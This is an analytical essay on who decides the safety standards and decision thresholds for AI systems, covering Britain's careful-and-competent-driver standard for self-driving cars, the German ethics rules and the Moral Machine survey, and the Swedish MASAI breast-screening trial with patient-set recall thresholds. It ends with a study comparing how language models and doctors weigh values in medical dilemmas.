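The standard came out of a long review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, two public bodies that advise on law reform. Their joint report of January 2022 describes a consultation on three possible standards. A self-driving car might have to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who doesn't cause a fault accident, or safer overall than the average driver.

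The Law Commissions listed these in descending order of safety, but how a given car fares depends on why it crashes. The rates below are invented.

| Crashes per million miles | Own fault | Someone else's fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Careful driver | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Car A | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Car B | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Car A never causes a crash, but it brakes so sharply that other drivers keep running into it. It beats the average driver and meets the no-fault standard, but falls well short of a careful driver, who anticipates other people's mistakes. Car B has the fewest crashes of all and meets the careful standard, but fails the no-fault standard because it causes a crash now and then. A regulator would prefer Car B if it cared about injuries and Car A if it cared about blame.

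Of the 89 people and organisations that answered, 24 favoured the average driver, 22 the careful driver and 5 the no-fault driver. The other 38 wanted a variation or something else. The Institute of Highway Engineers asked for at least 75% fewer casualties, since the industry had promised big reductions and should deliver them. Cycling UK thought a car should never do anything that would lose a learner points in a driving test. Thatcham Research wanted a comparison with a competent driver in a car with the most advanced driver assistance on sale. Transport for London, which aims to eliminate deaths and serious injuries by 2041, thought all three standards too low.

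Developers replied that a high safety standard would keep useful cars off the road. A car that is even 5% or 10% safer than people saves some lives at once, and its makers can improve it while it is in use. That is a good argument for using the average driver as the standard, but the Law Commissions noted that the average includes drivers who are drunk, drugged or disqualified. British courts often imprison such drivers when they kill someone. A regulator who adopted the average would accept occasional crashes like theirs as a normal part of running a fleet.

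Everyone who responded agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general. The Law Commissions concluded that how much safer depends on which risks the public will accept, and that ministers should therefore decide. They also insisted that regulators had to be able to measure whatever standard ministers chose.

### Why ministers chose the careful driver

In August 2022 the government proposed the careful and competent driver as the standard and asked for views. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles* (2024) reports that 56% were in favour, 39% against and 5% neutral. Officials derived these percentages from 66 responses, about 37 for and 26 against, by judging the tone of answers to an open question. None of the opponents thought the standard too strict. Among organisations, 73% were in favour. If that figure covers all the organisations that replied, about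 a third of the individuals supported the proposal.

Parliament then made the careful and competent driver the Act's minimum standard, which left ministers free to ask for more, but they have proposed not to. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the consultation paper of 17 June that contains the draft principles, gives two reasons. Nobody has defined a driver who is better than careful and competent, and when the Department asked people to describe one, they mostly described careful and competent driving again. International rules also use this standard, so a higher British one would mean extra requirements for manufacturers and would delay the cars and whatever safety benefits they bring.

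The lack of a definition is a weak reason, because careful and competent driving has no agreed definition either. Delay is a better reason, but how strong it is depends on numbers that the Department doesn't give. Suppose cars that meet the careful standard would prevent 100 injuries a year, and cars that meet a stricter standard would prevent 120 but arrive two years later. It would take 12 years for the stricter standard to prevent as many injuries in total, or three years if the delay were only six months.

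The Department also commissioned Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues to run six public workshops in three places on what people made of the phrase "careful and competent". Support for the standard was moderate, and it rose when participants understood that a careful driver is safer than an average one. Many found the phrase ambiguous. Participants could easily describe how a careful driver behaves but rarely mentioned crash rates, and one suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark. An earlier survey by DG Cities, one of the two firms behind the workshops, had found that a standard above careful and competent could significantly increase public support for the cars. Ministers can therefore fairly claim that the public accepts their standard, but not that people prefer it to a higher one.

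### Testing behaviour instead of counting crashes

Some people wanted the government to set a numerical standard, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, or a record as good as that of the safest tenth of drivers. The Department for Transport rejected this because a regulator has to decide before a car is in general use, when there are no crashes to count. British trials will be too small for reliable statistics for some time. The benchmark is also hard to set, since risk varies from road to road, police records miss many collisions, and some police forces have had trouble with their data.

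The arithmetic that Kalra and Paddock used for American roads supports the Department here. In 2022, 1,711 people died on British roads, where drivers cover a little over 320 billion miles a year. That is about 0.53 deaths per 100 million miles, well under half the American rate. A fleet would have to drive more than 550 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than the average British driver, and even further to show that it matches a careful one. Injuries are much more common, so comparing injury rates would take far fewer miles, but the fleet would still have to drive them.

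The draft therefore sets out ten principles for how a car should drive. Self-driving vehicles should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the road and the weather, and behave predictably. They should also improve road safety for all, interact safely with other road users and with the emergency services, stay within their design limits, and suit the territory where they operate. Britain's driving test agency has already helped to adapt its examiners' framework for human drivers to self-driving vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, which would define a careful driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

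The Department uses behaviour as a proxy for safety. It expects that if each car behaves like a careful driver, the fleet will be as safe as careful drivers are. This is a reasonable assumption for people, because a learner who copes with a busy roundabout can usually cope with a slightly different one. Software, however, may handle every situation on the examiner's list and then fail in one that no examiner thought to include. A regulator could also make the opposite mistake and reject a car that drives oddly but rarely hurts anyone. The Department accepts that automated cars may drive differently from people and bring different risks, which makes its assumption less reliable.

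Crash rates do matter later, because the Secretary of State must report every year on whether the fleet is meeting both aims. But the draft sets no threshold for failure. The Law Commissions had wanted regulators to suspend cars that consistently fell below a measurable standard. That standard would be easier to agree on now than after thousands of people rely on the cars.

Under the tenth principle, anyone who compares a self-driving car with human drivers has to use comparable places, and British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. The Department cites Waymo's crash figures as encouraging evidence, but those figures compare Waymo's cars with average American drivers, and some American states have more than four times Britain's rate of road deaths. Waymo's record therefore suggests only that its cars might meet the British standard.

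### When one group pays for another's safety

The sixth principle is that self-driving vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", which a fall in total injuries can hide. If, as in the earlier example, robotaxis cut a city's injuries by 65% but hurt 50% more cyclists, they would meet the Act's second aim but presumably violate the sixth principle.

The Law Commissions reported that many people wanted no group to face greater risk than now, and they expected the published standard to reflect this. The Department for Transport also writes that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. The draft principle is looser because it uses the word "disproportionate". If injuries to cyclists rose by 10% while the total fell by 65%, a minister could call the increase proportionate. The difference could affect many people, because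 those outside cars suffer most of the harm in cities. In London in 2019, 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were killed or seriously injured, compared with 575 car occupants.

### The same phrase in a UN regulation

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026, with support from Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, Britain and the United States. The regulations also use the competent and careful human driver as the standard. Manufacturers will have to run audited safety management systems, show that their testing methods are credible, and keep monitoring their cars after release.

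The regulation isn't in force yet. In a treaty notification dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. The regulation becomes binding unless more than a fifth of them do, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. UN News had expected it to take effect within about a month.

It is also not settled who will define a careful driver. In May 2026 the UK government's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) proposed that each manufacturer should explain how it determines and applies the standard, whether by comparison with a model of a reference driver or by looking at behaviour. This is practical, but it gives companies some say over the driver they have to match. At 30 miles per hour a car covers nearly 7 metres in half a second, so if a company's reference driver brakes half a second later, its car can take that much further to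 stop without being judged worse than a person.

In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, Lightwood (2026) told Parliament that British ministers would seek its approval for a final statement in 2027. The consultation closed in September, and the government doesn't seem to have published a response by early December. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the industry body ITS UK supports the draft as a sensible foundation.

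Others doubt that national government should decide alone. In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, Wolmar (2026), a transport journalist and long-time sceptic about the technology, complains that ministers, not Transport for London, are setting the timetable for the capital. He welcomes the London Assembly's call for more local accountability. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) covers congestion, accessibility, passengers' personal safety and taxi drivers' jobs as well as road danger. A city that considered all of these might refuse a fleet even if it drove well.

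### The German commission

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a 14-member Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, led by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Its members included professors of law, philosophy and computer science, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of the country's largest motoring club and the national federation of consumer organisations. No member came from a cyclists' or pedestrians' organisation. The commission published 20 rules in June 2017.

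The second rule lets the authorities license automated vehicles only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which the commission calls a positive balance of risks. This condition is close to the lowest of the three British options, and Waymo's record would meet it comfortably. Whether that record would also meet the British standard is not yet known, because nobody has measured how often careful and competent British drivers crash.

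The commission was much stricter about what a car may do to one person for the sake of others. If a crash is unavoidable, the car should hit an animal or an object rather than a person. The ninth rule forbids choosing between human victims by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of people injured may be justifiable. People who help create the risk must not sacrifice those who don't.

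These provisions are hard to reconcile, because a car programmed to hit one person instead of five looks much like a car that sets victims off against one another. The commission responded by considering the program before anyone knows who will be in a crash. If everyone has the same chance of being among the five, and the same chance of being the one, the program lowers everyone's risk, including that of the person it will one day hit. But these chances differ from person to person. Someone who usually walks alone gains less from the program than someone who usually walks in a group, and might even face a higher risk. The members didn't fully agree on this point and asked for more research.

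The German parliament made the ban on personal features law in 2021, when it amended the Road Traffic Act to cover driverless vehicles. The vehicles' accident-avoidance systems must give human life the highest priority, and they must not weigh lives by personal characteristics when danger to somebody's life is unavoidable.

### Forty million answers

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) asked the public instead. Visitors to the Moral Machine website saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed and chose whether it should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Each session had 13 such dilemmas. The groups differed in size, age, sex, fitness, social status and species, in whether they were inside the car or crossing the road, and in whether they were crossing legally. The paper analysed almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

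The website varied these features from one dilemma to the next, so the researchers could estimate how much each one mattered. Respondents most strongly preferred to spare people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones, which means that respondents chose the young about three times in four. They also favoured people who crossed legally and people of higher status and, to a lesser degree, fit people, women and pedestrians. Among individual characters, they most favoured a baby in a pushchair, and they spared criminals less often than dogs.

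| Preference in the survey | Under the German rules |
|---|---|
| People over animals | Required |
| More lives over fewer | Possibly allowed as general programming, but not by setting victims off against one another |
| Young over old | Forbidden |
| Women over men | Forbidden |
| Fit over unfit | Forbidden |
| High status over low | Forbidden, as a personal feature |

Only the first of these preferences fits the German rules easily. The preference for sparing the young conflicts with them most sharply, because it is one of the survey's three strongest and age is the first example on the commission's list of forbidden grounds. Awad and colleagues point out this conflict. They warn of a backlash when a car sacrifices children and think policymakers should have an explanation ready, but they don't argue that governments must follow the survey.

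The answers also varied by country. The researchers compared 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each and found three broad clusters. A mostly Asian and Middle Eastern cluster showed a much weaker preference for the young than the others did. A cluster made up largely of Latin American countries and some with French influence showed a stronger preference for the young and a weaker preference for people over pets. The third consisted mainly of North America and much of Europe. Respondents in countries with greater economic inequality gave more weight to social status, and those in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of people who crossed the road illegally. A manufacturer that followed these preferences would have to program its cars differently for different countries.

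The survey may not show what people want. Visitors chose to take part, and most were men, many of them in their twenties or thirties with a university education. A bigger problem is that every answer killed one group or the other, so nobody could say that the car should ignore age or status. The answers show whom people would spare when forced to choose, which is different from the rule they would like. Bigman and Gray tested this in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) by adding the option of treating the groups equally, and most people took it. On that evidence, the public may agree with the German commission.

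### Rare dilemmas and everyday risk

Many engineers think both the survey and the ninth rule deal with a situation that hardly ever happens. A car that detects an imminent collision will brake, and if it has time to compare the ages of two pedestrians, it probably has time to stop. It can't tell a doctor from a burglar or predict with certainty who will die. The rear-end collisions that make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes involve no choice of victim. Better detection of pedestrians at night would surely save more lives than perfect answers to the Moral Machine's dilemmas.

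That is a good reason not to spend much time on brake failures, but the moral question doesn't go away with them. Himmelreich argued in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018) that ordinary manoeuvres, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view, raise it too. A car that slows down less saves its passengers time and puts pedestrians at more risk. Its position in the lane matters in the same way. Suppose a fleet often has to pass between a cyclist and a lorry, with these invented results over a year:

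| | Cyclists injured | Car occupants injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Fleet, middle of the gap | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Fleet, nearer the lorry | 8 | 12 | 20 |

Keeping nearer the lorry causes the fewest injuries, but it makes car occupants worse off than they were with human drivers. Keeping to the middle of the gap makes both groups safer than they were with human drivers, but injures 5 more people a year than keeping nearer the lorry. Either position meets the German condition, since both reduce harm overall. The sixth British principle may favour the middle, depending on whether a minister thinks a 20% increase in harm to car occupants is disproportionate. The Moral Machine's respondents, who mildly preferred to spare people outside the car, might well choose the lorry side. The engineer who sets the position affects who gets hurt without picking a particular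 victim, and the fleet applies that setting thousands of times a day.

Personal features also play a different role in everyday driving. Under the seventh British principle, cars should take particular care around children, older adults and disabled people. This can be consistent with the German ban on distinguishing between people by such features. A driver who gives a child extra room does so because children run into the road and are easily hurt, and needn't believe that a child's life is worth more than an adult's.

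### Whose answer should count

One argument for having a legislature decide is that self-driving cars put people at risk who never agreed to ride in one, and those people can vote out a government that sets the safety standard too low. The Faculty of Advocates, which represents Scottish barristers, told the Law Commissions that what is safe enough is "quintessentially a policy decision rather than a legal or technical decision". Elected politicians can also weigh road safety against jobs, congestion and access for disabled people, which a panel on driving ethics has no mandate to do.

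Parliament chose a phrase and left ministers to define it, and they are leaving much of that work to examiners and manufacturers. Few people have taken part. Besides the 66 responses in 2022, a call for evidence in 2025 drew 80, according to the Department for Transport's summary, *Automated vehicles* (2026). Organisations sent 65 of the 80, and none of them was a disability group. Ministers also want the industry to grow. The Department expects self-driving vehicles to create a British market of up to £42 billion and 38,000 jobs by 2035, which gives it a reason to prefer a standard that manufacturers can meet soon.

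Experts have time to work out a rule's consequences and notice where it contradicts another rule. They can also protect people whom a majority would treat badly. Respondents to the Moral Machine survey were less willing to spare old people and homeless people, and the German commission's ban protects both groups. But nobody elected the commission, and two of its members worked for companies whose products it was writing rules for. The commission also did not answer the hardest question, whether a car may kill one person to save several. A panel with fewer lawyers and more economists might have been more willing to decide by the number of lives saved.

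A survey of forty million decisions can reveal a disagreement between experts and the public that 14 experts or 66 letters to a ministry would not. Turning the public's preferences into rules is much harder. They include prejudices, such as a preference for people of high status, that few people would defend aloud. They also depend on where people imagine themselves. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) found that most people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians, but would rather ride in a car that protected its passengers. Anyone who wants to follow the public therefore has to decide whether to ask people as passengers or as pedestrians, although most people are both.

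In Germany, experts drafted a rule and parliament later enacted it, which avoided the worst weaknesses of each approach. The experts' reasoning was public, so anyone could criticize it, and voters could hold legislators responsible for the result. A survey could have helped legislators see which rules they would need to defend, provided it let people answer that a car should treat everyone alike.

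## Breast screening: what the Swedish trial counted and whose values set the threshold

Breast screening falls somewhere between road safety, where somebody has to choose one standard for everyone, and a medical consultation, where a doctor can ask each patient which mistake she would rather risk. Each woman bears the consequences of her own result, but a screening programme examines hundreds of thousands of women, and its radiologists spend about a minute on each scan.

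### One radiologist or two

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, because the second finds some cancers that the first overlooks. Double reading takes a lot of work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could take over part of that work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. Women learned about the trial from their screening invitations, and 172 opted out.

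Transpara, a commercial program, gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The program also marked suspicious spots on scans that scored 8 or more, and it flagged roughly the top 1% of scans as extra high risk. Radiologists were told to recall the women in this extra-high-risk group for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

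People therefore made every decision in both groups. No group had its scans read by AI alone, so the results can't show whether AI alone would do better or worse than the two ways of dividing the work that the trial compared.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), an earlier report on the first 80,033 women, says that about three quarters of the scans in the AI group scored 1 to 7, and that radiologists found six cancers among these 30,464 scans. At 50 scans an hour, they spent about 100 hours reading for each cancer found. A health service that let the software clear these scans by itself would save that reading time but miss some or all of those cancers.

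The full results look good for AI support:

| | AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI support found 29% more cancers per woman, with 44% less reading and almost the same number of false alarms. After the first 80,000 women, the increase in detection had been 20%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to work with the software and come to trust it more. Lång and colleagues had warned that such trust could become over-reliance, which a 20-month trial might not reveal.

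### Why "12% fewer" isn't an established reduction

An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled scan. Some grow quickly after the scan, while others were visible on it but the radiologists overlooked them. The trial's main outcome measure was the rate of interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it.

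The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, hence the figure of "12% fewer interval cancers". The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data fit anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 41% of such trials. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* nevertheless presents the reduction as a fact. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

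The trial established non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. The researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, a ratio of 1.20. The upper end of the confidence interval is 1.18, so AI support passed narrowly. Showing that it was better would have required the whole interval to lie below 1.

Researchers use this design when a new method has another advantage, such as saving work, that makes it worth having even if it is only about as good. Choosing the margin is therefore partly a value judgement. Lång and colleagues explain that they set it by considering both reading work and interval cancers. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase would mean about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. AI support saves about 92,000 readings for the same number of women, or roughly 50 hours of a radiologist's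 time for each extra cancer. Someone who found that trade unacceptable might have set the margin at 15%, and the same results would then have been inconclusive.

### What the trial counted

Screening is mainly meant to prevent deaths from breast cancer, but too few women die of it within two years for a trial like this to compare deaths. Interval cancers are a sensible stand-in for deaths because they generally have a worse outlook than cancers found at screening. They are also a better stand-in than the number of cancers found. Lång and colleagues point out that tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, finds more cancers than ordinary scans but hasn't convincingly reduced interval cancers.

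The interval cancers in the AI group also looked somewhat less dangerous. Of these, 38 were larger than 20 millimetres, compared with 48 in the control group, and 43 were of types with a poorer outlook, compared with 59. Gommers and colleagues present these figures only as description, and the numbers are small enough that the differences could be due to chance.

The gap in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, is less likely to be due to chance. Screening with AI support caught 338 of 420 cancers, and double reading caught 262 of 355. Two randomly chosen groups of the same size should have about the same number of cancers, but the AI group had 65 more. Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards.

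Chance may account for some of the 65. Others may be cancers that AI support found early and that would have caused symptoms only after the follow-up ended. The rest would never have caused harm. Finding those is overdiagnosis, and it exposes women to surgery, other treatment and worry for no benefit. Doctors can't tell which patients were overdiagnosed, because a woman who has had a harmless cancer removed looks the same as a woman whose life the operation saved.

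Sensitivity counts every overdiagnosed cancer as a success. If all 65 were harmless, leaving them out would lower sensitivity with AI support to 273 out of 355, or 76.9%, and reduce the lead over double reading from 6.7 percentage points to 3.1.

Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they hadn't spread into the surrounding tissue and might never do so. Hernström and colleagues stress that none of the in situ increase was low-grade, the kind most likely to be harmless, and that about half was high-grade. However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade. There were also 10 more triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, although the totals were only 16 and 6. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), takes the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small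 and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But a small invasive cancer can be harmless too, particularly in an older woman who is likely to die of something else first.

A better test is whether AI support leads to fewer large tumours. Counting those found at screening and those found afterwards, there were 82 tumours larger than 20 millimetres with AI support and 96 without. That is encouraging, but chance could easily produce such a difference. The next screening round should provide more evidence, because if AI support found cancers early, there should be fewer left to find in that round.

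### Giving overdiagnosis a weight

Whether the trial favours AI support depends on how bad overdiagnosis is compared with an interval cancer. The number of overdiagnosed women is unknown, so the table compares different possible shares of the 65 with the 11 interval cancers avoided.

| Share of the 65 that were harmless | Women overdiagnosed | AI support is better if one interval cancer is worse than |
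|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5 | 0.6 overdiagnoses |
| 25% | 16 | 1.5 overdiagnoses |
| 50% | 33 | 3.0 overdiagnoses |
| 100% | 65 | 5.9 overdiagnoses |

Someone who thinks an interval cancer is ten times as bad as an overdiagnosis would choose AI support in every row. If they thought it only twice as bad, they would prefer two radiologists if more than about a third of the 65 were harmless. Someone who gives overdiagnosis no weight has little reason to object to AI support, since it raised only seven more false alarms.

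The table leaves out one benefit of AI support, which is finding cancers early that would have caused symptoms later. It may also overstate the reduction in interval cancers, since the 11 fewer cases may be due to chance. If the true reduction is zero, the case for AI support rests on earlier detection and the time it saves.

Radiologists did 48,444 fewer readings with AI support. At 50 readings an hour, that saves about 970 hours, or six months of one radiologist's work, which a health service could use to see other patients sooner. But those patients would mostly not be the women who have unnecessary operations, so the service would be trading one group's interests against another's. The trial reports also don't establish the price of the software, which could offset some of the saving.

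### Thresholds nobody chose for their values

In the AI group, a second radiologist read a scan if the software scored it 10. The software's makers had calibrated it to give each score to roughly a tenth of scans, so this threshold reflects how much work the people running the programme want it to do, and only indirectly how bad it is to miss a cancer.

The threshold can also shift without anyone deciding to change it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the version used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian scans. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one. The two versions were about equal for interval cancers. A clinic that installs the update and still sends every scan scored 10 to a second radiologist will be applying a different rule, even though the cutoff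 score is the same.

The threshold for recalling a woman depends on the radiologists, whose habits vary by country. They recalled about 2% of women in MASAI and over 6% in a Spanish study that Hernström and colleagues cite. The Spanish women were all aged 50 to 69, so the groups aren't quite comparable, but a threefold gap suggests that Swedish radiologists need stronger grounds for suspicion before they recall a woman. The same doubtful scan might lead to a recall in Spain and an all-clear in Sweden, without anyone asking the woman what she would prefer.

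### Letting each patient set her own

In 2022 the philosophers Birch, Creel and Plutynski and the imaging scientist Jha proposed that each patient's values should set the threshold. They describe three ways to turn an AI's probability into a decision. The software can apply a fixed threshold, such as 70%, and show the doctor only the resulting advice. It can show the doctor the probability and leave the decision to doctor and patient. Or it can combine the probability with a profile of the patient's values and recommend what suits her.

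They reject the fixed threshold because it lets a programmer decide, for every patient, how bad a missed cancer is compared with an unnecessary biopsy. They would accept either of the other two as long as a doctor also reads the scan. The patient's profile would come from a questionnaire before screening, much like those financial advisers use to assess how much risk an investor will tolerate. One question might be whether she would rather risk complications from surgery on a harmless tumour than miss a dangerous one.

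Two women might have scans that both suggest a 3% risk of cancer. If the first thinks a missed cancer would be 99 times as bad as a needless recall, her threshold for recall is 1%. If the second thinks it would be 19 times as bad, hers is 5%.

| | First woman | Second woman |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss if not recalled | 0.03 × 99 = 2.97 | 0.03 × 19 = 0.57 |
| Expected loss if recalled | 0.97 | 0.97 |
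| Better choice | Recall | No recall |

The doctor should recall the first woman and not the second, but their scans are equally suspicious, so any single threshold gets one of them wrong. At a threshold of 2%, the second woman gets a recall she doesn't want. At 4%, the first woman goes home with a risk she finds intolerable. The second mistake looks worse in the table, but that comparison is valid only if a needless recall is equally bad for both women. Asking each woman for a ratio in a questionnaire can't show whether it is.

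Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), which supports the proposal, suggests a threshold of perhaps 90% for a patient who is averse to treatment. By the same formula, she would have to think an unnecessary follow-up nine times as bad as a missed cancer, and hardly anyone thinks that about a recall for more tests. In MASAI fewer than a third of the recalled women had cancer, so sensible thresholds for screening are much lower.

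The early MASAI data also show how many women the choice would affect. The last column gives the weight at which recall becomes worthwhile for a woman whose risk is average for her row.

| AI score | Share of women | Cancers found per 1,000 | Recall is better if a miss is worse than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 76% | 0.2 | 5,000 false alarms |
| 8–9 | 16% | 4.7 | 210 false alarms |
| 10, not flagged | 6% | 30 | 32 false alarms |
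| 10, flagged | 1% | 278 | 2.6 false alarms |

Most women would agree with each other on what to choose in the first row, and also in the last. Reasonable women could disagree in the third row, which covers about 6% of those screened and has an average risk of 3%, as in the example. These figures use only the AI's score, though, and a radiologist's reading changes the odds. The radiologists recalled 227 of the 2,385 women in the third row, and 72 of them had cancer. The weight a patient gives to each outcome is therefore most useful after a radiologist has looked and is still unsure.

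### What patients said

The team also questioned patients for *Survey of patient advocacy groups regarding the use of AI* (Birch, Creel and colleagues, 2021). The respondents were members of groups affiliated with Washington University in St Louis, Stanford and Johns Hopkins. Stanford HAI calls these focus groups. Most respondents were comfortable with AI only if a person also read the scan. Most also worried that a doctor or a program might hide uncertainty from them, or handle it without considering their wishes.

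Members of advocacy groups have thought about cancer more than most people, so they may care unusually strongly about being consulted. But their view on human readers is common. In a 2025 American survey described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), fewer than 5% of respondents were comfortable with AI alone reading their mammogram. Neither result shows that patients would fill in a questionnaire about thresholds, or that they would be happier with the resulting decisions.

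### Unsettled preferences and shared costs

As Bundorf and Polyakova noted, many patients have no settled weights for a questionnaire to record, and many haven't heard of overdiagnosis. Their answers could depend on the wording. A woman who hears she has a 97% chance of being healthy may choose differently from one who hears she has a 3% chance of cancer. Her answer may also change later, after a friend falls ill. Birch and his co-authors accept that the wording could sway people and that some have no preference. They want patients to be able to override their usual answers, and they want a sensible default threshold for anyone who doesn't answer.

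That default matters because a busy programme might apply it to most women. Someone still has to choose it, so the proposal reduces but does not remove the power of whoever sets the common threshold.

The probability may also be too rough for fine distinctions. If the software's 3% could be anything from 1% to 6%, it doesn't justify different decisions for a woman with a threshold of 2% and one with a threshold of 5%. Birch and his co-authors suggest showing a range when the training data were thin. A range reflects the uncertainty more accurately, but it makes the decision harder for a patient who wanted a clear answer.

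A bigger problem is that each recall uses clinic time that other patients need. In the trial's AI group, radiologists recalled about 2,100 women per 100,000. If half the women in the third row of the table insisted on a recall because of their score, that would add about 2,700 recalls, more than doubling the total. Women with strong preferences would get more of a shared service, making everyone else wait longer.

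A health service could add the harm to others to the calculation. If that harm is *c* times as bad as a needless recall is for the patient, recall is worthwhile when the probability exceeds (1 + *c*) / (1 + *w*), where *w* is the patient's own weight for a missed cancer. If *c* is 1, every threshold doubles. The woman with a weight of 99 would have a threshold of 2% and would still get her recall, but a woman with a weight of 49 would have a threshold of 4% and would not. Patients could still set *w*, but the health service would have to set *c*, and taxpayers and other patients have a fair claim to a say in that.

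A programme also has reasons to treat everyone alike. It monitors its recall rate to see whether readers' performance is declining, which is harder if the rate also changes with patients' answers. Radiologists who read 50 scans an hour have no time to study a profile for each one. And if educated women give firmer answers than others, a questionnaire meant to respect everyone could widen existing gaps in care.

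These objections are strong against a separate threshold for every scan but weaker for doubtful cases. In the AI group, radiologists sent 3.8% of scans to a meeting where two of them decided together. A programme could consult the patient's answers only in those cases and keep one threshold for everybody else. This would add only modest work, and patients' values would count where the scan is least conclusive.

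### Rankings that hide a goal

The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall made a similar argument in 2019 about treatment, which leaves more time for conversation than screening does. Her example was Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that listed cancer treatments in green, amber and red and ranked them by statistics on survival without disease. She objected that patients don't all want the longest possible life, since someone with a terminal illness may choose comfort over more chemotherapy.

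McDougall thought it was too late for a doctor to discuss the patient's wishes once the list had appeared, because the patient would be reacting to a ranking based on someone else's goal. She called for "value-flexible" systems, which would have patients state what they care about and then rank the options accordingly. Such a system might even improve on ordinary practice, because many doctors never ask patients what they care about.

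Di Nucci (2019), in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, replied that McDougall had confused AI in general with machine learning, overlooked how large datasets could help to personalise medicine, and failed to separate advice from decisions. In MASAI, radiologists declined to recall most of the women the software had flagged, which gives the last point some support. But those radiologists could check the advice against the scan, whereas a doctor reading a ranked list can't tell from the list that it was ranked on the assumption that everyone wants to live as long as possible.

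Human advice has hidden values too. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* argues that AI is an opportunity to state them openly, because anyone who evaluates a system has to say what it should achieve. Stating the values is harder for a language model than for a program that ranks treatments by a stated measure, because researchers have to infer the model's priorities from its answers.

### The values that models apply by default

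In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 50 medical dilemmas to 12 language models and 25 American doctors. Each dilemma had two defensible options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or letting them leave. The researchers labelled how each option served or harmed four values: respect for the patient's wishes, the patient's good, avoiding harm, and fairness. They then estimated how much weight each value carried in each doctor's or model's choices.

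The doctors often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option was chosen by more than 70% of them. But each model nearly always repeated its answer when asked ten times, even in cases that split the doctors. Most models had priorities within the range found among the doctors. The four exceptions were GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro, which gave the patient's wishes between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 43.7% for the doctors as a group.

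The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. When other doctors relabelled the options, only 2 of the 12 models kept the same order of values, although the models furthest from the doctors were largely the same ones. The doctors were unpaid volunteers, mostly from academic hospitals, and OpenAI paid for part of the research. The results apply only to the model versions tested. Still, the gap on patients' wishes is so wide that labelling alone is unlikely to explain it.

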